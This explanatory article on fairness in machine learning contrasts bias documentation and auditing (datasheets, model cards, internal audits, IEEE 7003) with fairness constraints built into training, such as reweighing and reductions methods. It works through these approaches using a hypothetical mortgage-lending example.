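# Fairness in machine learning: documenting and auditing bias, or building constraints into algorithms

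## What makes a machine-learning system unfair, and what are the two ways of dealing with it?

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research and engineering that deals with whether automated decisions about people put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such rules to decide on loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In settings like these, law or ethics restricts different treatment on grounds such as race, sex, religion or disability, which the field calls protected attributes.

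There are two main ways to make machine-learning systems fair. One is to document bias by keeping a written record of where a system may treat groups differently, which someone then examines. The other is to write a fairness requirement into the algorithm, so that the finished system has to satisfy it. The reasons for preferring one to the other depend on how these systems learn and how people define unfairness numerically.

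### How a classifier learns from past cases

Most of the systems in this debate are classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will not repay". The textbook chapter *Fairness* uses the example of a bank that wants to automate its mortgage decisions. The bank has files on past borrowers. Each file contains features, which are facts known at the time of the application, such as income, other debts, past payments and the value of the home. It also contains a label, the recorded outcome that the bank wants to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid the loan. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that predicts the labels from the features as closely as possible.

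The formula usually gives a new applicant a score, which the bank can read as an estimated probability of repayment. The bank then picks a threshold and approves everyone above it. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that a threshold of one half minimises errors, which is best if lending to someone who defaults costs the same as refusing someone who would have repaid. For a bank, these costs are rarely equal. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a score of 0.8, so a sensible bank refuses applicants who score below that, including many who would probably have repaid.

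The algorithm is trained only to match the labels. It cannot distinguish a pattern the bank wants to use, such as people with heavy debts defaulting more often, from one the bank would be ashamed to use.

### Where bias gets in

Two MIT researchers, Suresh and Guttag (2019), argued in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", the usual explanation for an unfair system, covers too many different problems to help much in solving any of them. They imagined an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it gives women lower scores than they deserve. He also collects many more examples of women, but his model doesn't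 improve. The smile detector had been trained on too few women. The hiring model had been trained on plenty of women, but prejudiced raters had underrated them, and adding more of the same ratings could not correct that.

The engineer's problem was an unrepresentative sample. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image classifiers, is a real example. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a perfectly random sample can include too few people from a small group. Sikhs make up less than 0.2% of the US population, so a random sample of 10,000 Americans would contain fewer than 20 of them on average. Developers can also miss the problem if the test pictures underrepresent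 the same groups as the training pictures. In two standard benchmarks for face analysis, only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images showed darker-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on them and still score well overall.

The colleague's problem was the label. A label often stands in for something nobody recorded. Arrests stand in for crimes, a diagnosis for an illness, and grades for a student's success. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same conduct produces more arrests there, and a model trained on arrests will rate its residents as more dangerous. For the mortgage bank, repayment is a better label than the past decisions of its loan officers, because a model trained on those decisions would learn to copy the officers' prejudices.

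But even an accurate label can reflect past discrimination. American banks long refused loans in certain neighbourhoods or charged more there, a practice known as redlining, and homeownership is how many families build wealth. According to Federal Reserve figures cited in *Fairness*, white families had on average 7.8 times the wealth of Black families in 2019. A model that correctly predicts more defaults among poorer applicants will pass the effects of the old discrimination on to the next generation. People disagree about whether to call this bias, and more data will not settle the disagreement. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the answer depends on a prior assumption. Someone who assumes that the groups are equal underneath will regard the difference in the data as a distortion, while someone who assumes that the data describe people accurately will regard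 it as a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

Deleting a protected attribute, such as race or sex, from the data mostly fails as a remedy because of proxies, which are features that carry information about the attribute without naming it. An address, for example, can stand in for race. Weak proxies can also add up. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation alone hardly identifies anyone's sex, but a browsing history with hundreds of them identifies it rather well. If the attribute helps to predict the label, a model trained without it will reconstruct it from the other features and make much the same decisions. Deletion can also do harm where the attribute matters for good reasons. Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differ across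 ethnic groups and between the sexes, so one formula for everybody may suit nobody. Benger and Ligett have also proved that when the remaining features only partly reveal the attribute, it may be impossible to make a score mean the same thing in every group.

Finally, a sound model can become unfair through the way people use it. Some US courts have used tools meant for predicting future offending to help set the length of sentences. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes a common case in which an organisation lets a system act by itself although its makers designed it to assist a person. A company may also move a model to a new setting. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, gives the example of an employer that takes a tool built for screening nursing applicants and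 uses it on applicants for information technology jobs, where the skills and the balance of men and women are different.

### One set of loans, three verdicts

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 people from group B apply to the bank. Of these, 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 40%. The bank's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are the same in both groups. A table that compares decisions with true outcomes is called a confusion matrix, and each group has its own.

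| | Group A: would repay | Group A: would not | Group B: would repay | Group B: would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| Refused | 12 | 32 | 8 | 48 |

If approval is the "positive" decision, the 48 and the 32 in the top row are true positives, and the 8 and the 12 beside them are false positives, loans that will go bad. The refused repayers are false negatives, and the refused non-repayers are true negatives. Many lenders predict default instead of repayment, which swaps "positive" and "negative" in these terms and often causes confusion. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of non-repayers who get one.

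The bank's model is fair by one well-known test, called equalised odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this test, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. For the bank, P(approved | would repay) must be the same in both groups, and so must P(approved | would not repay). The model passes exactly, because in each group it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The paper also proposed a looser condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match.

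The bank approves loans for 48 + 8 = 56 people from group A and 32 + 12 = 44 from group B. These selection rates, 56% and 44%, do not satisfy demographic parity, which requires P(approved) to be equal across groups. The impact ratio measures the size of the disparity by dividing the lower rate by the higher, which here gives 44/56, or 0.79.

That number is just below a threshold used in American employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Justice, adopted the guidelines containing this four-fifths rule in August 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations,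 2016). The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, a description that fits these. The rule covers hiring and promotion, not mortgages, but if it applied here, one more approval in group B would raise the ratio to 45/56, or 0.80, and the bank would pass.

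A flawless model, which approved every repayer and nobody else, would do worse on this test. It would accept 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.67. Demographic parity is also easy to satisfy in a way that helps no one. The bank could keep its 56 careful approvals in group A and hand out 56 loans in group B by lottery. The selection rates would match, but about 34 of the loans in group B would go bad, against 8 in group A. *Classification* points out that such careless selection gives group B a bad track record, which then looks like a reason to distrust its members.

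A third test, predictive parity, applies only to the people who got a loan. It requires that the same share of them would repay in each group, so P(would repay | approved) must match. In group A, 48 of the 56 approved applicants would repay, or 86%. In group B, 32 of 44 would, or 73%. An approved applicant from group B is therefore nearly twice as likely to default as one from group A.

| Measure | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
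|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Share of repayers approved | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| | Share of non-repayers approved | 20% | 20% | Holds |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 56% | 44% | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 73% | Fails |

The same 200 decisions pass one fairness test and fail the other because the groups have different base rates. Group B has more non-repayers, so approving 20% of them produces more bad loans, and approving 80% of its smaller number of repayers produces fewer good ones. When base rates differ, a model that approves some good loans and some bad ones cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

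The three tests also have versions for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, called independence, separation and sufficiency, and researchers have proposed dozens of variations. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes one that matters for lenders, which compares approval rates only among applicants who share a chosen characteristic, such as a similar income. The result depends on which characteristic is chosen. For example, an employer that requires an unnecessary degree to keep a group out will look fair if the comparison covers only people with degrees.

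### A record to judge, or a condition to meet

Bias documentation is a written record, kept while a system is being built and used, of where its data, features and outputs may treat groups differently and what its makers did about it. For the mortgage model, the makers might record which years and branches the loan files came from, that the label is repayment rather than an officer's opinion, that postcode correlates with race, and that the impact ratio was 0.79. In a bias audit, the makers or outsiders examine the system, its records or its results for differences between groups. Neither documentation nor an audit changes the model. Both give people such as managers, regulators, judges and journalists the facts of the case, and those people then decide what is fair. They may decide that 0.79 is acceptable for this product, that the bank should stop using postcodes, or that it should scrap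 the model.

A fairness constraint is a formal condition on how a model treats groups or individuals. Engineers can enforce it by reweighting the past cases before training, adding the condition to the algorithm's objective during training, or setting separate score thresholds for each group after training. The resulting model meets the condition, at least on the data the engineers had. If the bank required selection rates to lie within five percentage points of each other, the model above would fail, and the bank would have to approve fewer people from group A, more from group B, or both. Whoever chooses the measure, the groups and the tolerance decides in advance what is fair, and that decision applies to every applicant.

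A bank can both audit its model for bias and build constraints into it, and the two approaches share most of their arithmetic. Fairlearn's software defines a constraint as a condition of equality between groups and measures how far a model departs from it, so the same 0.79 can be a finding in an audit or a violation that the algorithm has to correct. Good documentation would include which constraint the engineers chose and why, and an audit could check whether it still holds for this year's applicants. The dispute is over which approach a bank, or a legislature, should mainly rely on to make the decisions fair.

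The example of the two engineers provides the best argument for documentation. The right remedy depends on where the bias came from, and a formula that uses only decisions and labels cannot identify the source. If the hiring model has to satisfy equalised odds, it will match the prejudiced ratings equally well for men and for women, which leaves the women underrated. *Classification* argues that meeting such a criterion does no good when the label is bad, and that these criteria are better used to reveal problems. Suresh and Guttag add that a condition suitable for hiring can be wrong for medicine, where sex and race may help to explain a patient's symptoms. Somebody also has to choose among measures that contradict each other. That choice is a judgement about what people owe one another, and it seems wiser to make it knowing the facts of the case. Publishing error rates by group may also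 push a company to collect better data.

The case for constraints starts from the fact that documenting bias, however honestly, does not by itself change who gets a mortgage. The bank can record the 0.79 and go on refusing 56 of every 100 applicants from group B. Ordinary training won't necessarily fix this either. According to *Classification*, it tends to produce a score that means roughly the same thing in each group, and when base rates differ, such a score generally comes with unequal error rates. Anyone who wants equal error rates or equal selection rates therefore has to ask for them. Leaving the condition out is also a choice about fairness, but one that nobody has to take responsibility for. A constraint forces the bank to state its standard in a form that an outsider with the data can check, and it applies to every applicant. This matters more with software than with a prejudiced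 loan officer, because software can decide far more applications than one person can.

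## How is bias recorded in data, features and outputs?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers proposed separate ways to record bias in each part of a machine-learning system. Datasheets describe the data, surveys measure what people think of the features, and model cards report how the finished model treats different groups. Other procedures combine such documents into a single record that an auditor can follow, and one of these procedures is now a formal standard.

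### Data: datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset makers do the same. They wrote questions in seven groups, ordered by the stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

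The makers explain who created and funded the dataset, when they collected it, and whether they observed the facts directly, got them from people's reports or inferred them from other information. They also describe the larger set that the examples came from, how they chose the examples, and how they checked that the sample represents that set. If the data identify subgroups of people, such as age groups, the makers give the size of each. An engineer who had recorded these details for the smile detector trained on too few women would have seen the problem before training it.

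In a datasheet, the makers describe the label, any known errors, and how they cleaned the data. Datasheets are weaker on labels because no question requires the makers to prove that a label measures what it is supposed to, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not serve as such proof. The makers of the hiring model could have answered truthfully that its label was a suitability rating from earlier assessors, without realising that the assessors were prejudiced, though a suspicious reader might have questioned the ratings.

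Dataset makers are supposed to read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and to write the answers by hand. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating this because they want people to think about what they are doing. When they tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced compliance questions with factual ones that an engineer can answer without making a legal judgement.

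"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and that finding bias often takes demographic information that the dataset's creators don't have, sometimes because of privacy. For example, a bank that never recorded its borrowers' race cannot report how many of them were Black.

Datasheets are still in use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats them as the existing standard and proposes adding questions about security. *The German Commons* (2025), which presents 154 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of German text for training language models, includes a completed datasheet. In it, the dataset's makers describe how they filtered the text, dropped duplicate paragraphs and removed personal information. They also had to judge whether their procedure had achieved its purpose, and they concluded that it had, so a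 datasheet can include its makers' assessment of their own work.

### Features: asking people what is fair to use

Even if a bank knows where its postcode data came from, it may not know whether it should use that data. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues proposed putting that question to the public. They defined a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider all of its features fair to use. If U is everyone in the survey and U_f is the people who accept feature f, the process fairness of a set of features is |⋂ U_f| / |U|, where the intersection runs over all the features in the set.

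Suppose the bank asks 100 customers about three features, and 95 accept the use of income, 90 past payments and 40 postcode. The model's process fairness is the share of customers who accept all three, which the bank has to count separately because these figures don't determine it. If 35 customers accept all three, the score is 0.35. Adding a feature can never raise the score, but if 88 customers accept both income and past payments, dropping postcode raises it to 0.88.

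The researchers surveyed 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about the fairness of using nine features to predict whether a defendant would offend again. The features came from public data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. The workers judged whether using each feature was fair, whether it would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. Their answers for five of the features were as follows.

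| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it increases racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Each question has its own measure. To measure feature-accuracy fairness, for example, the researchers first test whether a feature improves the model. If it does, they also count the people who accept the feature on that condition.

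They then trained 512 models, one for each combination of the nine features. The most accurate was right 68.1% of the time, but its process fairness was only 0.12. That is lower than the 21% who accepted race, the least popular feature, so some people who accepted race must have objected to other features. A model that used only prior offences had a process fairness of 0.95 and was right 63.0% of the time. A model with no features scored 1.00 but was right only 55.6% of the time, so process fairness means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

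Two years later, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, repeated the exercise with 200 workers and added data on police stops in New York. Models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because the features people approved of were only weakly related to race in these datasets. They also used the survey results as a fairness constraint, by having an algorithm pick the most accurate set of features that kept unfairness below a chosen limit.

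People object to the use of some features for reasons other than discrimination. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire. In the Mechanical Turk part of the sample, a majority considered five of them unfair, including school record and the criminal history of friends and family, although none of the five is a protected attribute. In a pilot survey, the most common reason for a judgement was whether the information was relevant. Respondents agreed strongly on only two features, the current charge and the defendant's own criminal history. Much of the disagreement seemed to be about facts, such as whether a feature causes people to offend, rather than about morals. A single formula could predict more than 85% of the judgements from people's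 beliefs about a feature.

A bank using this method has to decide whom to ask. In the 2018 survey about COMPAS and police stops, answers were similar across race and gender, but very conservative workers accepted more features than very liberal ones did. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies of such opinions, found that 23 took place in the United States. A majority may also be comfortable with a feature that mainly hurts a minority.

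*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) adds that the surveys take a long time and that people may change their minds as they learn more. Some researchers have replaced the surveys with feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) uses it to measure whether a model reaches its decisions in a similar way for different groups, and *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) trains models to do well on that measure. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still describes this work as emerging. Feature attribution is faster than surveys, but it doesn't measure whether people consider a feature fair to use. A model that relies on postcode equally for everyone could score well even if most people think no lender should use postcodes. *Algorithmic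 Fairness* also points out that the result depends on the attribution technique.

### Outputs: model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a document of one or two pages. The document has nine sections, covering the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The details include any fairness constraints the engineers imposed.

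The main innovation is to break down results by group, and then by combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women got neither kind of job. Separate tables of hiring by sex and by race would not have shown this.

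"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting four error rates for a classifier. In the bank's mortgage model, the false positive and false negative rates are the same for both groups, but the other two rates differ. The false discovery rate, the share of approved applicants who will default, is 14% in group A and 27% in group B. The false omission rate, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, is 27% in group A and 14% in group B. A model card with only the first two rates would not show these differences.

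Small groups make such figures uncertain. If the bank tests its model on only 40 repayers from group B and approves 32 of them, the true approval rate could plausibly be between about two thirds and nine tenths. The range would be wider for a smaller subgroup, such as older women in group B. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want cards to include confidence intervals, which show this uncertainty.

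One of their sample cards describes a smile detector they tested on photographs of celebrities. It missed more smiles on men's faces than on women's, and when it judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong most often for older men. The photographs had no labels for skin type, so the card lists skin type as a possible source of error but gives no results for it. Another card compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did better after its developers worked on the problem, so a card for the first version would not have described it accurately.

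A model card's reliability depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, and also recommended outside audits.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

Outside auditors can usually only feed cases into a finished product and look at the results, often after the product has harmed someone. Employees can inspect the training data and earlier versions before launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), by a team most of whom were at Google, proposes an internal audit that uses this access. The audit has five stages, each of which produces documents.

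| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and whom it might harm | Product requirements and ethical principles; ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Work out who built which part, interview them and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the necessary records exist | Checklist; datasheets; model cards |
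| Testing | Try to make the system fail, especially for vulnerable groups | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and recommend what to do | Plan for reducing risks; design history file; summary report |

The product team supplies the requirements and, ideally, the datasheets and model cards. The auditors write the reviews, the checklist and the final report, and the two teams work together on the plan for reducing risks. If a record is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it.

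Much of this comes from older industries. The list of possible failures follows failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team works out in advance how a design could fail and how serious each failure would be. The design history file, which comes from medical devices, collects the documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

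Raji and colleagues imagine a consulting firm auditing two products. The first is a smile detector for photo booths. In tests, the detector works less well for some groups, so the firm retrains it on more varied faces, lets customers switch it on themselves and launches it. The second is a tool for detecting child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. After this audit, the firm may cancel the project. Auditors can advise against having a model at all, whereas engineers who only add a fairness constraint have usually already decided to build one.

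Both cases are invented, so they illustrate the procedure without proving that it works. The auditors work for the company they audit, and the paper warns that an audit can turn into reputation management. The paper does not specify how close the results for different groups must be before a company can call a model acceptable.

### Standards that require reasons

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for this kind of record, IEEE 7003-2024. It took seven years to develop and came out in January 2025, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a news item from Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham. IEEE (2024) lists the standard as active and offers it for free. The standard covers how to choose test data that can reveal bias, how to state the limits within which a system has been validated, and how to stop users from misreading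 its results, for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes a bias profile as a store of every consideration about bias, from a system's first design until its retirement. A model card covers one version of a model, while a bias profile should also contain the decisions that led from one version to the next. IEEE's working group distinguishes harmful bias from the productive bias that a system needs to do its job. A lender, for instance, has to favour people who are likely to repay, so it must explain which differences in treatment it wants rather than promise to have none.

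The most detailed scheme is probably *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis, translated from the 2021 German original. Developers first rate how much harm unfairness could do, with automated lending in the highest category. They then identify the groups at risk, define what fairness means for the product, and choose one or more measures of it. An appendix lists 19 definitions of such measures. For each measure they choose, developers set a target interval and explain why it is appropriate.

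After that, developers document what they did about bias in the data, during training and after training. They may do nothing, but they have to justify that in writing. If the model misses a target, they must record that too. The catalogue also requires them to watch for changes after launch, because a model that learns from new data can become unfair and a new law can change what counts as fair.

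*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline of its kind, but notes that it is over 100 pages long and can be cumbersome. For example, a developer looking for every step that concerns data has to search six separate chapters.

A short record for the mortgage model could combine these formats. The results below match the earlier example of 200 loans, and the other entries are invented. In this example, the bank tested the model on past borrowers because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

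| Part of the system | What the bank found | What it decided, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Data: sample | Files from 40 branches, 2012 to 2020. Refused applicants are missing. | Use the files for now. Buy credit records to see how refused applicants did elsewhere. |
| Data: label | Repayment, taken from payment records. | Prefer this to officers' past decisions, which may reflect prejudice. |
| Feature: postcode | Correlates with race. Process fairness is 0.35 with it and 0.88 without it. | Test a version without postcode before the next release. |
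| Output: error rates | Approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups. | No action. The target was a gap of at most five percentage points. |
| Output: selection rates | 56% and 44%, an impact ratio of 0.79. The target was 0.80. | No action. One more approval in group B would meet the target. |
| Output: defaults among approved applicants | 14% in group A and 27% in group B. | No target. The bank gave priority to equal error rates. |
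| Use | Validated for first mortgages only. | Block its use for other loans. Repeat all tests every six months. |

The bank's reason for leaving the impact ratio at 0.79 is rather weak. If one more approval would meet the target, the bank could review the borderline cases again. Because the bank wrote its reason down, a regulator or a new manager can challenge it.

### Looking for the cause in the whole pipeline

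Each row of such a record also points to something the bank could change. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, argue that developers should deal with unfairness in this way, by examining the whole pipeline, from the decision whether to build a model at all through defining the problem, collecting data, training and testing to everyday use. They complain that teams often pick a fairness measure somewhat arbitrarily and enforce it at a single point. This leaves the cause of the unfairness in place, can reduce accuracy unnecessarily, and sometimes widens the gap it was supposed to close.

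In their alternative, a team that finds an unfair result lists the choices that might have caused it, changes the most likely one, retrains the model and measures again. For example, if predicting the wrong thing caused the disparity, the team changes the label. It repeats the process until the result is acceptable and keeps testing after launch.

Black and colleagues support this with the case of Upstart, an American lending company. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate its lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the approval rates of Black and white applicants. They ruled out the usual fairness algorithms, apparently because letting race influence the model could itself break the law. Instead, they trained models on different combinations of features and used race only to compare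 the results. They found a less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate model, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its own. Black and colleagues think that tools for examining the whole pipeline might have found a better model faster, which is plausible but untested.

Finding the cause is also hard. Black and colleagues tested this on 37 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, teams had half an hour to explain why a system was unfair and suggest remedies. The team working on child welfare suggested that the tool was unfair to Black communities because it recorded only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused the problem. Several teams blamed "biased data" and suggested collecting more, a vague diagnosis that Suresh and Guttag had warned against. The exercise was too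 short to show what professionals could do in several weeks, but Black and colleagues have seen similar difficulties among people who build such systems for public agencies. Research is of limited help to them because most of it concentrates on the modelling stage and neglects how organisations define the problem or monitor a system in use. As a first step, Black and colleagues propose pipeline cards, which take developers through the choices at each stage.

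Even with better tools, some differences between groups would come from causes outside the bank's pipeline. If redlining makes people in group B default more often, for example, the bank has to decide how much that history should affect who gets a loan.

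## How are fairness constraints built into an algorithm?

Once a bank has decided how much a group's history should affect who gets a loan, engineers can build that decision into the model as a fairness constraint before, during or after training. Most research has focused on methods used during training. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of 341 studies, which counted 212 publications on methods used during training, 123 on methods used before it and 56 on methods used after it.

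### Before training: reweighing

Suppose that a job agency has records from employers who favoured white men for senior posts. A model trained on these records would favour white men too. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe several ways to remove such discrimination from the data before training. One of them, reweighing, leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more than others. Each past case gets this weight:

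weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it really is. Suppose the bank's training files contain 100 borrowers from group A, of whom 60 repaid, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 repaid. Each group makes up half of the files, and so do the repayers. Repayers from group A make up 0.3 of the files, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or about 0.83.

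| | Group A: repaid | Group A: did not | Group B: repaid | Group B: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Weight | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Weighted number | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group repays, so repayment is no longer related to group. The algorithm now gives 1.5 times as much weight to a mistake about a repayer from group B as to one about a repayer from group A, which pushes it towards approving more people from group B.

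Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels. In their example, employers had hired four out of five men and two out of five women. To find how many labels to change in each group, they multiplied the gap in hiring rates by the sizes of both groups and divided by the total number of people, which gave 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. They relabelled one rejected woman as hired and one hired man as rejected, choosing the woman and man whom an ordinary model had placed nearest the borderline. For the bank's files, the same formula gives 0.2 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10, so the bank would mark ten defaulters from group B as repayers and ten repayers from group A as defaulters. Relabelling may be a sensible correction to hiring records that reflect prejudice, but the bank knows who repaid, so it would be falsifying its own data.

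Reweighing doesn't guarantee a fair model. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an experimental comparison of fair classifiers, explains that the method assumes a model's decisions will probably be independent of group when people use it if group and label are independent in the training data. When Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), it only about halved the difference in selection rates.

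They also worked out what reweighing does to individual scores. Their result applies to logistic regression, a standard formula for turning features into a probability, when the formula fits the data and includes group membership. For everyone in group g, reweighing changes the logarithm of the odds by

logit P(repay) − logit P(repay | g),

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the bank's files, the odds of repayment are 1 to 1 overall and 1.5 to 1 in group A. Reweighing therefore divides the odds of every applicant in group A by 1.5, and it multiplies the odds of every applicant in group B by 1.5. Someone with an 80% chance of repaying would get a score of 73% in group A and 86% in group B. If the bank lends only to people who score at least 80%, it will in effect demand an 86% chance of repayment from group A and a 73% chance from group B.

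When groups differ in size, the smaller one gets the larger adjustment, because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate. Ionescu and colleagues show how this can do harm by repeatedly simulating 10,000 people, some of whom had a condition, such as an illness, that a model was supposed to detect. In one version, a minority making up 20% of the population had the condition more often than the majority did, at 13.5% against 10%. Reweighing cut the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases from about 10 percentage points to about 2. But about three quarters of that improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, where the share missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so developers would not notice the harm unless they checked each group's error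 rates, which a model card reports.

The labels in these simulations were accurate. If doctors had often failed to diagnose the minority, the data would show too few cases in that group, and reweighing would raise the group's scores and correct some of the bias. So reweighing can do harm or good depending on why the groups differ, and the engineers have to find out the reason some other way.

### During training: putting a price on unfairness

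Reweighing gives engineers little control over how fair the model will be. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, instead make fairness a condition of the training problem. For demographic parity, the problem is to

minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y)
subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | group = a) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ c for every group a.

Here h is the model, X stands for an applicant's features, Y is the label, and 1 means approval or repayment. The first line minimizes errors. The second requires every group's selection rate to be within c of the overall rate. The bank's two groups are the same size, so setting c to 0.025 keeps their selection rates within five percentage points of each other.

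Equalised odds has the same form, except that it compares people with the same label. Predictive parity doesn't have this form because it compares only approved applicants, and which applicants are approved depends on the model the algorithm is still choosing.

Ordinary training algorithms minimise errors and have no way to handle such a condition. Agarwal and colleagues therefore turn the problem into a contest between two players. A learner chooses the model, and an opponent sets a price λ on each way of breaking the condition. The learner has to pay

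L = error + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − cₖ),

where k runs over the possible violations, such as approving too many people from group A. The learner tries to make L as small as possible, and the opponent tries to make it as large as possible.

In the first round the penalties cancel out, so the learner trains an ordinary model. If this model approves too many people from group A, the opponent raises the penalty for doing so. The learner then trains another model under the new penalties, the opponent adjusts them again, and the two steps repeat. The penalty for breaking a condition rises with how much the models have broken it over all rounds so far, but the total of the penalties has a fixed limit. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its average strategy.

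Suppose that after some rounds the penalty is 0.1 for approving too many people from group A and 0.1 for approving too few from group B. The method divides each penalty by the group's share of the data, which is one half, so approving anyone from group A adds 0.2 to the loss and approving anyone from group B subtracts 0.2. A wrong decision still adds 1. If an applicant from group A has probability p of repaying, the average loss is (1 − p) + 0.2 for approval and p for refusal, so the learner approves the loan only if p is at least 0.6. In group B, the threshold is 0.4. Without the penalties, it would be 0.5 for both groups.

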